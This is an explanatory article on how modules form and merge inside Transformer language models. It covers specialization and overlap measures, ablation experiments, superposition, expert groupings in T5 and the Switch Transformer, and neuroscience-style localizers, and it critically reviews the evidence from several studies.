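# How modules form and merge inside Transformer language models

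## What counts as a module in a Transformer

A Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Researchers find groups of components inside trained models that matter far more for one kind of task than for others, and call these groups modules. Modules form during training, without anyone assigning one part of the network to grammar and another to arithmetic.

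A companion question concerns content that reaches a model in two forms, say a fact in English and the same fact in French. The model may handle both with one internal representation, or it may have learned the content twice. Merging is the process by which forms that had separate representations come to share one. (Machine learning also uses the word for averaging the weights of two finished models, which is a different subject.)

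### The parts of the network

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The layers don't replace the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives it as a sum:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\sum_{c}\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

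Here $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$ is the update from component $c$ in layer $\ell'$. Components in different layers are connected only through the residual stream. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by its weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its result.

Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, uses these weights to average transformed versions of the vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows that the output of a layer's attention block is the sum of its heads' outputs. The feed-forward network comes after the heads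 and works on each position separately.

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a Transformer's weights, and most of the experiments on modules concern them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write such a layer as a sum over neurons (leaving out small constant terms):

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}} \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

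The vector $x$ is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The dot product $w_i \cdot x$ measures how well $x$ matches the neuron's input weights $w_i$. The function $\sigma$ converts this match into the neuron's activation, which is near zero for most weak or negative matches. The activation then scales the output weights $v_i$, and the result is added to the stream. In the gated version used by many recent models, the activation is itself a product of two values computed from $x$, but each neuron still contributes an activation times a fixed output vector, as *Weight Patching* (2026) explains.

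Because the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, an experimenter can delete a neuron by dropping its term, which leaves the other terms in that layer unchanged. The order of the terms doesn't matter either, so neuron 17 is no closer to neuron 18 than to neuron 9,000. Unlike a brain region, a group of neurons in a Transformer has no location, so researchers have to find it by some other property.

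Some models come with groups built in. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with several, called experts, and adds a router, a small set of weights that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to one or a few of them. The Switch Transformer that Zhang and colleagues studied has 16 experts in every second layer. Its designers chose the number and size of the experts, and training determined which tokens go to each one. Researchers can also group the neurons of an ordinary feed-forward layer into experts after training, without changing what the layer computes.

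Pre-training is the long first stage of training, on general text. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through pre-training, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers run the same test on the model at different points in its training.

### Two tests for a module

A module is a set of components that is specialized, meaning it matters much more for one function than for others, and separable, meaning an experimenter can test it apart from the rest.

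Specialization is the degree to which a component matters for one function and not for others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the word to any function that consistently recruits only part of a system, and keeps "modular" for cases where this is very pronounced. There is no agreed line between the two. One way to put a number on the degree comes from Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They take a score for how much a group matters to its own task and to another task, and compute

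$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose that removing a set of neurons lowers accuracy by 20 points on arithmetic and 2 points on grammar. The index is 18/22, or 0.82. If the losses were 2 points and 0.2 points, the index would still be 0.82, even though removing the set would barely affect either task. A report of the index therefore has to include the raw losses.

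Two functions are separable if one can fail while the other survives. Neuropsychologists use a strict test for this called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A but spares B, and damage to another region impairs B but spares A. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) adopts this criterion for artificial networks. Both results are needed because, if deleting some neurons ruins arithmetic but leaves grammar intact, arithmetic may just be more vulnerable to any damage. To rule that out, deleting a different set of neurons must ruin grammar but leave arithmetic intact.

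A module can be necessary for a task, sufficient for it, or both. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) switch off one group of neurons to see whether the model needs it, then switch off all the other groups to see whether that one is enough. An arithmetic module in a language model would probably not be enough by itself, because other parts of the model have to turn the digits in the text into input it can use. Experiments on large models mostly test whether a module is necessary.

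### Structural and functional modules

Everything above concerns what a group of components does, but an older idea of a module concerns wiring. A structural module is a group of units with dense connections inside the group and sparse connections to everything else. A functional module is a group of units that the network uses together for a task. Béna and Goodman tested whether the two coincide in small networks whose wiring they could control.

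Their network had two halves of 100 neurons, each fully connected inside, and each half received an image of a handwritten digit. The network as a whole had to output one of the two digits when both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half therefore needed only one bit from its neighbour, odd or even, and could leave the rest of the work on the neighbour's digit alone. Béna and Goodman varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that existed. As their measure of structure they used $Q$, which compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share that random rewiring would give. For this network

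$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so $Q$ runs from 0 (everything connected) to 0.5 (two isolated halves).

At $Q = 0.35$, with about 18% of the possible cross-connections present, the halves showed little or no specialization. Even this fairly small share of connections was enough to involve both halves in both digits. Two of the three measures of specialization did not rise until $Q$ passed 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the cross-connections were left. The third began to climb earlier but stayed low until about 0.4. These networks are tiny and recurrent, so the thresholds don't transfer to Transformers, but the result shows that wiring can look modular while the functions are thoroughly mixed.

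Conversely, neurons in a Transformer can easily share a function without being structurally connected. Two neurons in the same feed-forward layer have no connection to each other. They compute in parallel and add their results to the same residual stream. If both push the output towards the right verb form, they belong to the same functional group.

Neurons in different layers connect only through the residual stream. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, measure the alignment between an earlier neuron and a later one as the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. Most of these products are close to zero. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, a neuron's activation stayed close to normal when Knittel and Pfister kept its inputs from a small subset of the earlier components and replaced all the others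 with their averages. These connections are sparse but not necessarily modular, since the few strong ones might not form clusters. Golechha and colleagues looked for clusters of connections directly, in an image classifier, and found that even with a division into two, only about 60% of the squared weight was inside clusters, compared with 50% for a random division.

According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), a map drawn from the weights covers every channel the model permits, while activations show which channels particular inputs use. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) grouped the dimensions of the stream by how strongly their values correlate and found between 6 and 87 groups in every layer. The correlations don't establish what these groups are for, and only an intervention could show whether any task depends on them.

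### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Counting neurons is not a good way to find modules, because many neurons have more than one function. A polysemantic neuron becomes active for several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Deleting that neuron to test one function damages the others too.

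The best-known explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and we assume the model represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. Superposition means the model represents more features than the space has dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so three features have to overlap. If they are at 120 degrees to one another, for instance, a reading along any one direction also picks up $\cos 120° = -0.5$ times the value of each of the others. This interference does little harm if the features are rare, because two of them are seldom present together, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes the $-0.5$.

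*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller case, in which two features share a single dimension. We can picture one feature taking the positive numbers and the other the negative ones. The best linear readout recovers half the variance of each feature, but a readout that cuts off at zero recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare enough.

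Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although people often treat polysemantic neurons as proof of it. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't interfere with each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

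A neuron-by-neuron search would miss two functions arranged as in the rotation example. Saha and colleagues show this in recurrent networks trained on several small tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks with softplus activation functions, deleting task-specific neurons gave a clear double dissociation, scoring 0.59 on their index, but the same procedure scored 0.00 in networks with tanh. When they learned a rotation of the activation space and deleted directions instead of neurons, the tanh networks scored 0.37, and a less constrained linear transformation raised the score to 0.47.

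They report the same pattern for syntax and meaning in language models, but that evidence is weaker. The abstract describes it as ablation, whereas the main experiments on language models measure only which sentences lie near one another in each subspace. Searching through transformations also raises a general problem, because a freer search is more likely to find a separation that the model doesn't use. Testing on held-out data, as Saha and colleagues do, partly addresses this problem. I think we can still safely conclude that a clean separation at the level of neurons is good evidence for a module, but that failing to find one at that level is poor evidence that two functions share their machinery.

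### Three measures, and what chance would give

The simplest measure is overlap. Rank all neurons by importance for task A, keep the top slice, do the same for task B, and count how many neurons are in both sets. The Jaccard index divides that count by the number of neurons in either set:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Zhang and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the size of one set, whereas the Jaccard index divides it by the number of distinct neurons across both sets, so their measure gives a higher figure for the same overlap. For two sets of 1,000 neurons with 230 in common, their measure is 23% and the Jaccard index is 230/1,770, or 13%.

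Neither number means much without the value that chance would produce. Let each set be a random fraction $p$ of all neurons. A given neuron is in both sets with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$, so for large networks the expected index is very nearly

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For the top 0.1%, $p = 0.001$ and the chance level is about 0.05%. On Zhang and colleagues' measure, the chance level is $p$. They kept the top 1% of neurons in each layer, which gives a chance level of 0.01, and their untrained models showed overlaps of around that value.

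*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares the top neurons for 46 tasks in four domains, such as language and physical reasoning, at several cutoffs. Applying the formula to this case gives the chance column below.

| Neurons kept per task | Chance | Tasks in different domains | Tasks in the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
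| top 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| top 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| top 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Tasks from different domains share far fewer neurons than tasks from the same domain, but far more than random sets would. At the 0.1% cutoff, the same-domain overlap index is over 250 times chance, and the different-domain index, 3.0%, is some 60 times chance. In the smallest of the six models, where each set holds 1,311 neurons, an index of 3.0% means about 76 shared neurons, while two random sets of that size would share one or two. The largest same-domain index, 14.1%, is the smallest relative to chance, at between five and six times.

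The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be listed as important. Important neurons in these models concentrate in the middle and late layers, so the formula understates the chance level. If they all lay within one-fifth of the network, the chance level at the 0.1% cutoff would rise fivefold, to 0.25%. A fairer baseline would use random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real ones.

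Overlap shows which neurons two tasks share. Ablation tests whether that sharing affects performance. Researchers remove the neurons that rank highest for task A, then measure how much accuracy drops on A, on B and on unrelated tasks. Because models have millions of neurons, researchers often rank them with attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect, and ablate only the highest-ranked ones.

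The size of the loss depends heavily on what replaces the removed activation. Han and colleagues tried three replacements in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For formal reasoning tasks, setting the activations to zero lowered accuracy on other tasks in the domain by 6.2 points, and setting them to their average lowered it by 8.0. Using the values from a version of the problem with a different answer lowered it by 32.9, because that replacement actively supports a wrong answer. In all three cases the loss in other domains was far smaller, so the comparison between domains is more reliable than the size of any one loss. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because if two groups can each do the same job, deleting either one changes nothing and both look unimportant.

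Cosine similarity compares activations and needs no list of neurons. Give the model the same content in two forms, record the activation vectors $a$ and $b$ at the same layer, and compute

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves it unchanged, so it still works when neurons are polysemantic. Random vectors in a large space have a similarity near 0, but a model's activations often share a large component whatever the input. If that shared component is as long as the part specific to each input, two unrelated sentences will score about 0.5. The right baseline is therefore the similarity between unrelated inputs in the same model. A high score shows that two vectors are alike, but showing that later layers treat them alike requires an intervention.

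### Three events that go by the name of merging

Suppose a trained model answers questions about capital cities in English and French, using nearly the same neurons for both languages. This overlap could have developed in at least three ways. An English module and a French module may have formed separately and then fused into one that kept parts of both. A single shared module may have formed from the start. Or the English module may have started handling the French questions too, while the French module decayed.

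If merging means that separate representations become shared, then representations that were shared from the start never merged. The final model shows high overlap and high cosine similarity whichever history produced it, so researchers need checkpoints to tell the histories apart. In particular, they need to identify the neurons that mattered for French early in training and ablate those same neurons late in training.

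| History | Overlap early in training | Overlap late in training | Late ablation of the early French neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules fuse | low | high | hurts both languages |
| Shared from the start | high once the model can answer in either language | high | hurts both languages |
| English takes over | low | high | hurts neither language |

Ablating the early English neurons would not help, since the loss would appear in both languages under all three histories.

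Real checkpoints are messier than the table because neurons can change function during training without any merging or decay. Zhang and colleagues found that the functions of experts had largely stabilized after about 15% of training, while those of individual neurons took until about 75%. A neuron that mattered for French at the 10% mark may therefore have a different function by the end. So a fading French set is evidence of a takeover only if the early English set has kept its role over the same period. If both have faded, the neurons have changed function more generally, and tracking whole experts is likely to be more informative than tracking neurons.

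If two modules form and merge between consecutive checkpoints, they will look like one module that was shared from the start. Showing that a module was shared from the start therefore also requires closely spaced checkpoints around when the model first answers correctly in either language.

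## Groups of neurons that act as experts in T5

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues looked for modules in pre-trained Transformers and studied when they appear during training. They used T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and the Switch Transformer, a variant of T5 with built-in experts. Both models are small and old by today's standards, and the tests covered only the encoders. The study still matters because later work builds on it and because of its main claim, that groups of neurons settle into their functions much earlier in training than individual neurons do.

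### What a single neuron can predict

To find out what neurons are for, Zhang and colleagues made a list of 576 possible functions, which they call sub-functions. Each is a yes-or-no problem, and they fall into three families. The largest family has 529 problems, each of which involves telling 100 sentences that use one sense of a word from 100 that use another. Another 39 problems concern facts. Each has 400 statements about one relation, such as a country and its capital, and mixes true statements with false ones made by swapping in the wrong name. The last 8 problems come from standard language-understanding datasets and include judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing.

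Zhang and colleagues then measured how well each neuron's activation, by itself, separates the two classes. For each input they took the neuron's highest activation at any token, and they sorted the inputs by this value. They scored the sorted list by average precision, which is calculated by finding the share of examples so far that are positive at each positive example, then averaging those shares. If the order is positive, negative, positive, negative, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A neuron that separates the classes perfectly scores 1, and one that doesn't help separate them scores about 0.5 when the classes are the same size. They also scored the reversed list, so that a neuron whose activation drops for one word sense counts too, and they called the higher of the two scores the neuron's predictivity.

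Each layer has thousands of neurons, so the best one will score above 0.5 by luck, and the scores need to be compared with those from an untrained copy of the model. The best neurons in the trained models scored far higher than the best in the untrained ones. For the eight tasks, the best score rose with depth, while for word senses and facts it varied little from layer to layer. The top neurons for two problems also overlapped more when both problems came from the same family. Untrained models didn't show this difference, so similarity between the datasets can't fully explain it.

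Predictivity is only a correlation, though. A neuron that responds to the word "river" will predict one sense of "bank" even if no later layer uses its output.

### Grouping neurons without changing the model

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding experts in T5, which was not designed with any. The researchers had noticed that few feed-forward neurons are active at once. In a fine-tuned T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. T5's activation function sets every negative value to zero, so an inactive neuron adds nothing to the output and the model could skip it. Grouping neurons that tend to be active together would let the model skip whole groups.

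The 2021 study formed such groups in two ways. One is to cluster the neurons' input weights into groups of equal size, since neurons with similar input weights respond to similar inputs. The other is to count how often each pair of neurons is active together, and then divide the layer so that pairs with high counts stay in the same group. In both cases the grouping only reorders the neurons. Let $W_1$ hold the input weights, one column per neuron, let $W_2$ hold the output weights, one row per neuron, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders them. Leaving out the constant terms,

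$$\sigma(xW_1)\,W_2 = \sigma(xW_1P)\,P^{\top}W_2$$

The "experts" of T5 are therefore only labels on neurons, and the model under test is the original T5.

The models kept over 95% of their original performance when they used only 10% to 30% of their feed-forward weights, chosen anew for each input. The 2021 study presents this as evidence that the groups have functions, but its own baseline of random groups makes that doubtful. On a reading-comprehension test, the full T5-Large scored 81.3%. When a small trained network chose which groups to use, and only a fifth of the neurons were used, the model scored 79.0% with groups based on joint activity and 75.0% with random groups. When the groups were chosen by their actual activations instead, the scores were 80.8% and 80.0%. Most of the saving comes from the low number of active neurons, and random groups work almost as well, so a separate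 test is needed to determine whether the groups have functions.

### The test for a functional expert

The 2023 study divided each T5 layer into 16 experts, the same number as in the Switch Transformer. For every sub-function, Zhang and colleagues marked the 1% of each layer's neurons that had the highest predictivity. They then counted the marks in each expert across all the sub-functions in a family. They called a group a functional expert if random placement would produce a count at least that high with a probability below 0.001.

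The modularization degree measures how concentrated the marks are:

$$\text{degree} = \frac{r_i / n_E}{Mk / N}$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of marks in expert $i$, $n_E$ the number of neurons in an expert, $M$ the number of sub-functions, $k$ the number of top neurons for each sub-function, and $N$ the number of neurons in the layer. In a layer of 3,072 neurons split into 16 experts of 192, the 8 tasks with 31 top neurons each give 248 marks, or 15.5 per expert if they spread evenly. An expert with 51 marks has a degree of 51/15.5, or 3.3. By a binomial calculation, an expert in this layer needs at least 29 marks to pass the test, so a functional expert here has a degree of at least about 1.9.

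The results for T5, with the share of experts that passed and their average degree, were as follows.

| Model and grouping | Word senses: share | Degree | Facts: share | Degree | Tasks: share | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.26 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 1.20 | 6.1% | 1.03 | 0.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 2.00 | 21.4% | 2.69 | 12.0% | 3.28 |

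In the trained model, a quarter of the random groups passed the test for word senses, far more than its threshold of 0.001 would suggest. The test treats the sub-functions as independent, but a neuron that ranks high for one pair of word senses often ranks high for others too. Such a neuron raises its group's count for many sub-functions at once, which makes uneven counts common. The MoEfication groups therefore have to pass more often than the random ones, and for word senses the margin is modest.

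An appendix to the study avoids this problem by testing each sub-function separately. Random groups then passed 0.1% of the time, as expected with a threshold of 0.001, and the MoEfication groups passed 3% to 4% of the time in all three families. This is better evidence than the main table, although 4% of 16 experts is less than one expert per layer for a given sub-function.

Random groups have an average degree of only 0.22 on the tasks, even though a functional expert must hold more than its fair share of marks, because Zhang and colleagues score the degree as 0 where there is no functional expert. If the average runs over layers, as seems likely from the numbers, 0.7% of 16 experts means that at most about one layer in nine has a functional expert, and the experts in those layers must have a degree of around 2. The fair comparison for tasks is then 3.3 against about 2, which is a clear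 difference but much smaller than the fifteenfold gap between 3.3 and 0.22.

A more basic objection is that some concentration follows from the method itself. MoEfication groups neurons that respond to similar inputs, and such neurons will have similar predictivity for almost any problem. The natural control would be an untrained T5 with MoEfication groups, but the comparison with untrained models used only random groups.

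The Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem, because its designers fixed the experts before training and no method selected similar neurons. In that model, 35% of experts were functional for word senses, 26% for facts and 22% for tasks, compared with 23%, 5% and 0.3% of random groups. More of its experts are functional than T5's, but their degrees are only 1.5 to 1.6, which means each holds a less concentrated set of top neurons.

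### Disturbing the experts

To test whether T5 depends on these groups, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of whole experts in the last four layers, where predictivity for the tasks was highest. For this experiment, they divided each layer more finely, into 96 experts. They ranked the experts by total predictivity on four datasets, added noise to the highest-ranked ones, and measured accuracy on those four datasets and five others.

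Disturbing 10% of the experts in those layers, around 3% of the experts in the encoder, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. Once the disturbed share passed 6%, noise in whole experts did more damage than noise in the same number of individually chosen neurons. This held even when those neurons had the highest total predictivity, and also on the five datasets not used in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that neurons in an expert work together, so a highly predictive neuron can't do much without the rest of its group.

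The experiment shows that T5 depends on something in these experts, but the control disturbed random neurons rather than randomly chosen whole experts, so part of the extra damage might come from disturbing any set of similar neurons. The experiment also measured only task accuracy. If the same noise had also ruined the model's handling of word senses and facts, the experts would be important to the whole model rather than specialized for tasks. A double dissociation would require a second set of experts whose disturbance ruined factual knowledge but left task accuracy intact.

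For the Switch Transformer, Zhang and colleagues instead restricted the router in the last four layers to the functional experts for a task, or to an equal number of non-functional ones, and then fine-tuned part of the model on 128 examples. Accuracy averaged over seven tasks was 73.2% without a restriction, 74.5% with only functional experts and 72.8% with only non-functional ones, so excluding the functional experts lowered it by less than half a point. On one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the model did slightly better without them than with no restriction. The largest gap between the two restricted versions was 5.3 points, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but most gaps were about as small as the variation between the eight runs. Fine-tuning may also have adapted the remaining experts to make up for the missing ones. These results are weak evidence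 that the Switch Transformer needs its functional experts.

The 2023 study's experiments cover word senses, facts and whole tasks, and Zhang and colleagues name syntax and discourse among the functions they left out. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), which simulates the language disorder aphasia by damaging experts in a mixture-of-experts model, goes further than those experiments when it cites the study as direct evidence that different experts become responsible for "distinct linguistic phenomena".

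### Do experts settle before neurons?

To see when the groups appear, Zhang and colleagues trained a T5 and a Switch Transformer from scratch on 40 gigabytes of web text for 200,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. The share of functional experts rose quickly and then stayed roughly level. In the Switch Transformer, it fluctuated strongly around step 20,000 and took longer to settle, perhaps because an expert that the router doesn't select for a token learns nothing from that token.

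Zhang and colleagues also ranked the neurons in each layer by predictivity for each sub-function, and computed the rank correlation between consecutive checkpoints. They did the same for experts, scoring each expert by the average predictivity of its neurons. The correlation for experts reached 0.9 about 15% of the way through training, while the neurons did not stabilize until about 75%. They call this pattern coarse-to-fine, meaning that the modular structure forms first and the functions of individual neurons settle later.

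An average over 192 neurons is steadier than a single neuron, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether random groups would give the same result as the experts. The random groups' rankings stabilized notably more slowly. Averaging alone doesn't explain the result, because in a random group it shrinks the lasting differences between groups just as much as it shrinks the random changes from one checkpoint to the next.

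But the control doesn't rescue the coarse-to-fine reading. Suppose a neuron's predictivity is the sum of a lasting part shared with its expert (variance $G$), a lasting part of its own ($B$) and a part that changes at random at every checkpoint ($E$). The correlations between checkpoints for neurons and for experts of $n$ neurons are then

$$r_{\text{neuron}} = \frac{G+B}{G+B+E}, \qquad r_{\text{expert}} = \frac{G+B/n}{G+B/n+E/n}$$

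With $G = 0.1$, $B = 0.4$, $E = 0.5$ and $n = 192$, the correlation is 0.5 for neurons, 0.98 for experts and about 0.5 for random groups. The expert rankings look finished while the neuron rankings look half random, even though both lasting parts are fixed from the beginning and nothing is learned in stages. Real training is messier, but the example shows that a gap between 15% and 75% can arise without any coarse structure coming first. The measurement does support the claim that the neurons in an expert have something in common that lasts from early in training.

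A further difficulty with T5 is that Zhang and colleagues grouped neurons by their similarity at the last checkpoint, then looked back at how those groups had behaved earlier in training. This favours neurons whose similarity lasted, and would miss a group that formed early and later broke up. Clustering the neurons afresh at each checkpoint and measuring how far the groupings agree would be a better test. The Switch Transformer's experts existed from the first step, so the early stabilization in that model doesn't depend on a grouping chosen afterwards. But its router sends each expert its own stream of tokens, which may give the expert's neurons something in common that neurons in an ordinary layer don't share.

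A high correlation between neighbouring checkpoints also means only that the ranking is changing slowly, and slow changes can add up. If ten consecutive intervals each had a correlation of 0.9 and the changes were independent, the first and last rankings would correlate at only about 0.35. The true figure is probably higher because the actual correlations continued to rise after the 15% mark, but a direct comparison with the final checkpoint would be needed to measure it.

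The study's appendix has some evidence that the structure keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues tested whether word-sense problems about similar words share their most predictive experts. In the lowest expert layer of the Switch Transformer, this tendency appeared quickly and stayed, but in three higher layers it rose at first and then fell steadily to nothing. Those higher layers apparently first divided the problems by word similarity and later stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the coarse structure is complete early and only details are added afterward.

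### Later tests of the same kind of group

Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, asked whether the hidden groups are useful in fine-tuning. Their method, emergent mixture-of-experts (EMoE), clusters the neurons of one or two late feed-forward layers by input weights, typically into 64 experts. For each token, it keeps the quarter or half of the experts whose average input weights best match the token's vector and switches off the rest. This requires no new weights. In the main experiments, they kept the feed-forward layers frozen and trained only small matrices added to the attention layers.

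The gains were mostly small. The average score over eight language-understanding tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1 for BERT-Large and from 84.6 to 85.5 for GPT2-XL. For the 30-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 56.2% to 57.1%. The exception was a T5 model trained on six tasks at once, whose score rose from 65.7 to 73.3. Qiu and colleagues expected a larger effect there because the tasks can interfere with one another.

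The gain comes entirely from training. A model fine-tuned with some experts switched off kept its advantage when all of them were switched back on, but switching experts off only after ordinary fine-tuning didn't help on average. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the unselected neurons interfere with learning. Training with only those neurons gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, even though they outnumbered the neurons in the selected experts.

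Random groups lowered the average score by 0.11 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, so the choice of groups clearly matters, though it is less clear that the neurons' functions are the reason. EMoE picks an expert by the average of its neurons' input weights. In a random group, that average poorly represents the individual neurons, so EMoE would choose badly whatever the neurons did. Qiu and colleagues also found that the eight tasks used somewhat different experts, though all of them used certain experts often. *EMO* (2026) trains a router so that experts specialize during pre-training, rather than looking for groups in a finished model.

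Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, studied Mistral 7B, a newer and much larger language model than T5. They selected neurons for each kind of text by comparing each neuron's average activation on that text with its average on a general mixture. They then deleted enough of the selected neurons to lower next-token accuracy on that text by about 20%. This took 3.4% of the neurons on average.

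Deleting a group of neurons often reduced accuracy mainly on the kind of text the group was selected for. Deleting the neurons for biology cut accuracy on biology text to 78% of its normal level, while physics text stayed at 98% and chemistry text at 96%. Deleting the neurons for code cut accuracy on a separate collection of code to 80% and hardly affected the science texts. But there were exceptions. The neurons selected for philosophy papers mattered most for the proceedings of the European Parliament, where deleting them cut accuracy to 44%, while deleting the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves cut it only to 78%. These exceptions suggest that neurons' activity on a kind of text does not reliably show whether the model needs them for it.

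Pochinkov and colleagues also ran the selection on an untrained copy of the model and found that similar kinds of text already shared neurons, in much the same pattern as in the trained model. They suggest that training refines a structure present from the start. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain the same words, and a network with random weights responds to the same words in the same way. Under either explanation, overlap between similar texts in a trained model is not enough to show that the model has learned a module.

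They ran the control that was missing for T5. They clustered the neurons of the trained and untrained Mistral models in the same way, into 128 groups per layer, and measured how unevenly the selected neurons fell among the groups. The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained model, so clustering alone does not explain the concentration, though this rests on a single untrained copy. The groups matched kinds of text most closely in the early and late layers and less closely in the middle, where similar input weights are a weaker guide to the kind of text a neuron serves.

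## Separate neurons for language, formal, social and physical reasoning

Zhang and colleagues took their list of functions from datasets and Pochinkov and colleagues took theirs from kinds of text, but other studies borrow one from neuroscience. Brain-imaging researchers have mapped several brain networks that support different kinds of thinking. The language network responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of invented words. The multiple demand network is active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. The theory of mind network supports reasoning about what other people believe, want and feel, and a fourth network supports intuitive physics, such as judging whether a stack of plates will fall. People with damage confined to the language network can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic or work out what someone else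 believes. Several groups have asked whether language models develop a similar division.

### A language test from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the language network in a person's brain with a localizer, which compares two conditions that differ mainly in the function of interest. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to 18 language models, using ten in each experiment. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then looked for units whose activation was larger for the sentences. A unit in this study is one number in the residual stream at the output of one layer, not a feed-forward neuron. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units, and the 1,310 with the clearest difference are its language units.

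Setting the top 1% of units to zero lowered the average score on three language benchmarks from 73 to 45. Doing the same to random units lowered it only to 71. Gemma-2B, a small model, fell from 81% to 52% on a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing scores 50%. Small sets of language units also predicted brain recordings from people reading sentences better than random units did. This advantage was no longer statistically significant for sets of 1%, the size that did the most damage when set to zero.

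It is less clear that these units are specialized for language. Without them, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", which looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of grammar. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that a model in this state can't perform any task given in words. The experiment therefore shows that the units are necessary for language tasks, but it doesn't show that language can fail while reasoning still works.

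The ablation method adds to the doubt. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a model's activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance after zeroing a unit may come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the unit's function. Zeroing units that normally have very large activations would do the most harm, and a random 1% of units would contain few of them. Zeroing a number in the residual stream also deletes what every earlier component has written there.

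Two further localizers gave mixed results. One contrasted hard sums with easy ones to find an equivalent of the multiple demand network. The other contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps to find an equivalent of the theory of mind network. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, removing the selected units lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's score from 40% to 32%, while removing random units did not lower it. Qwen2.5-3B lost about nine points whether the selected units or random ones were removed. Falcon-7B scored 25% before any ablation, which is the score expected from guessing among four options, so ablation could hardly lower it.

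A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more negative results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the selected units did no more damage than ablating random ones, and on the mathematics test, ablating the least active units did more. Ablating the arithmetic units also hurt performance on theory of mind tests more than ablating the theory of mind units did.

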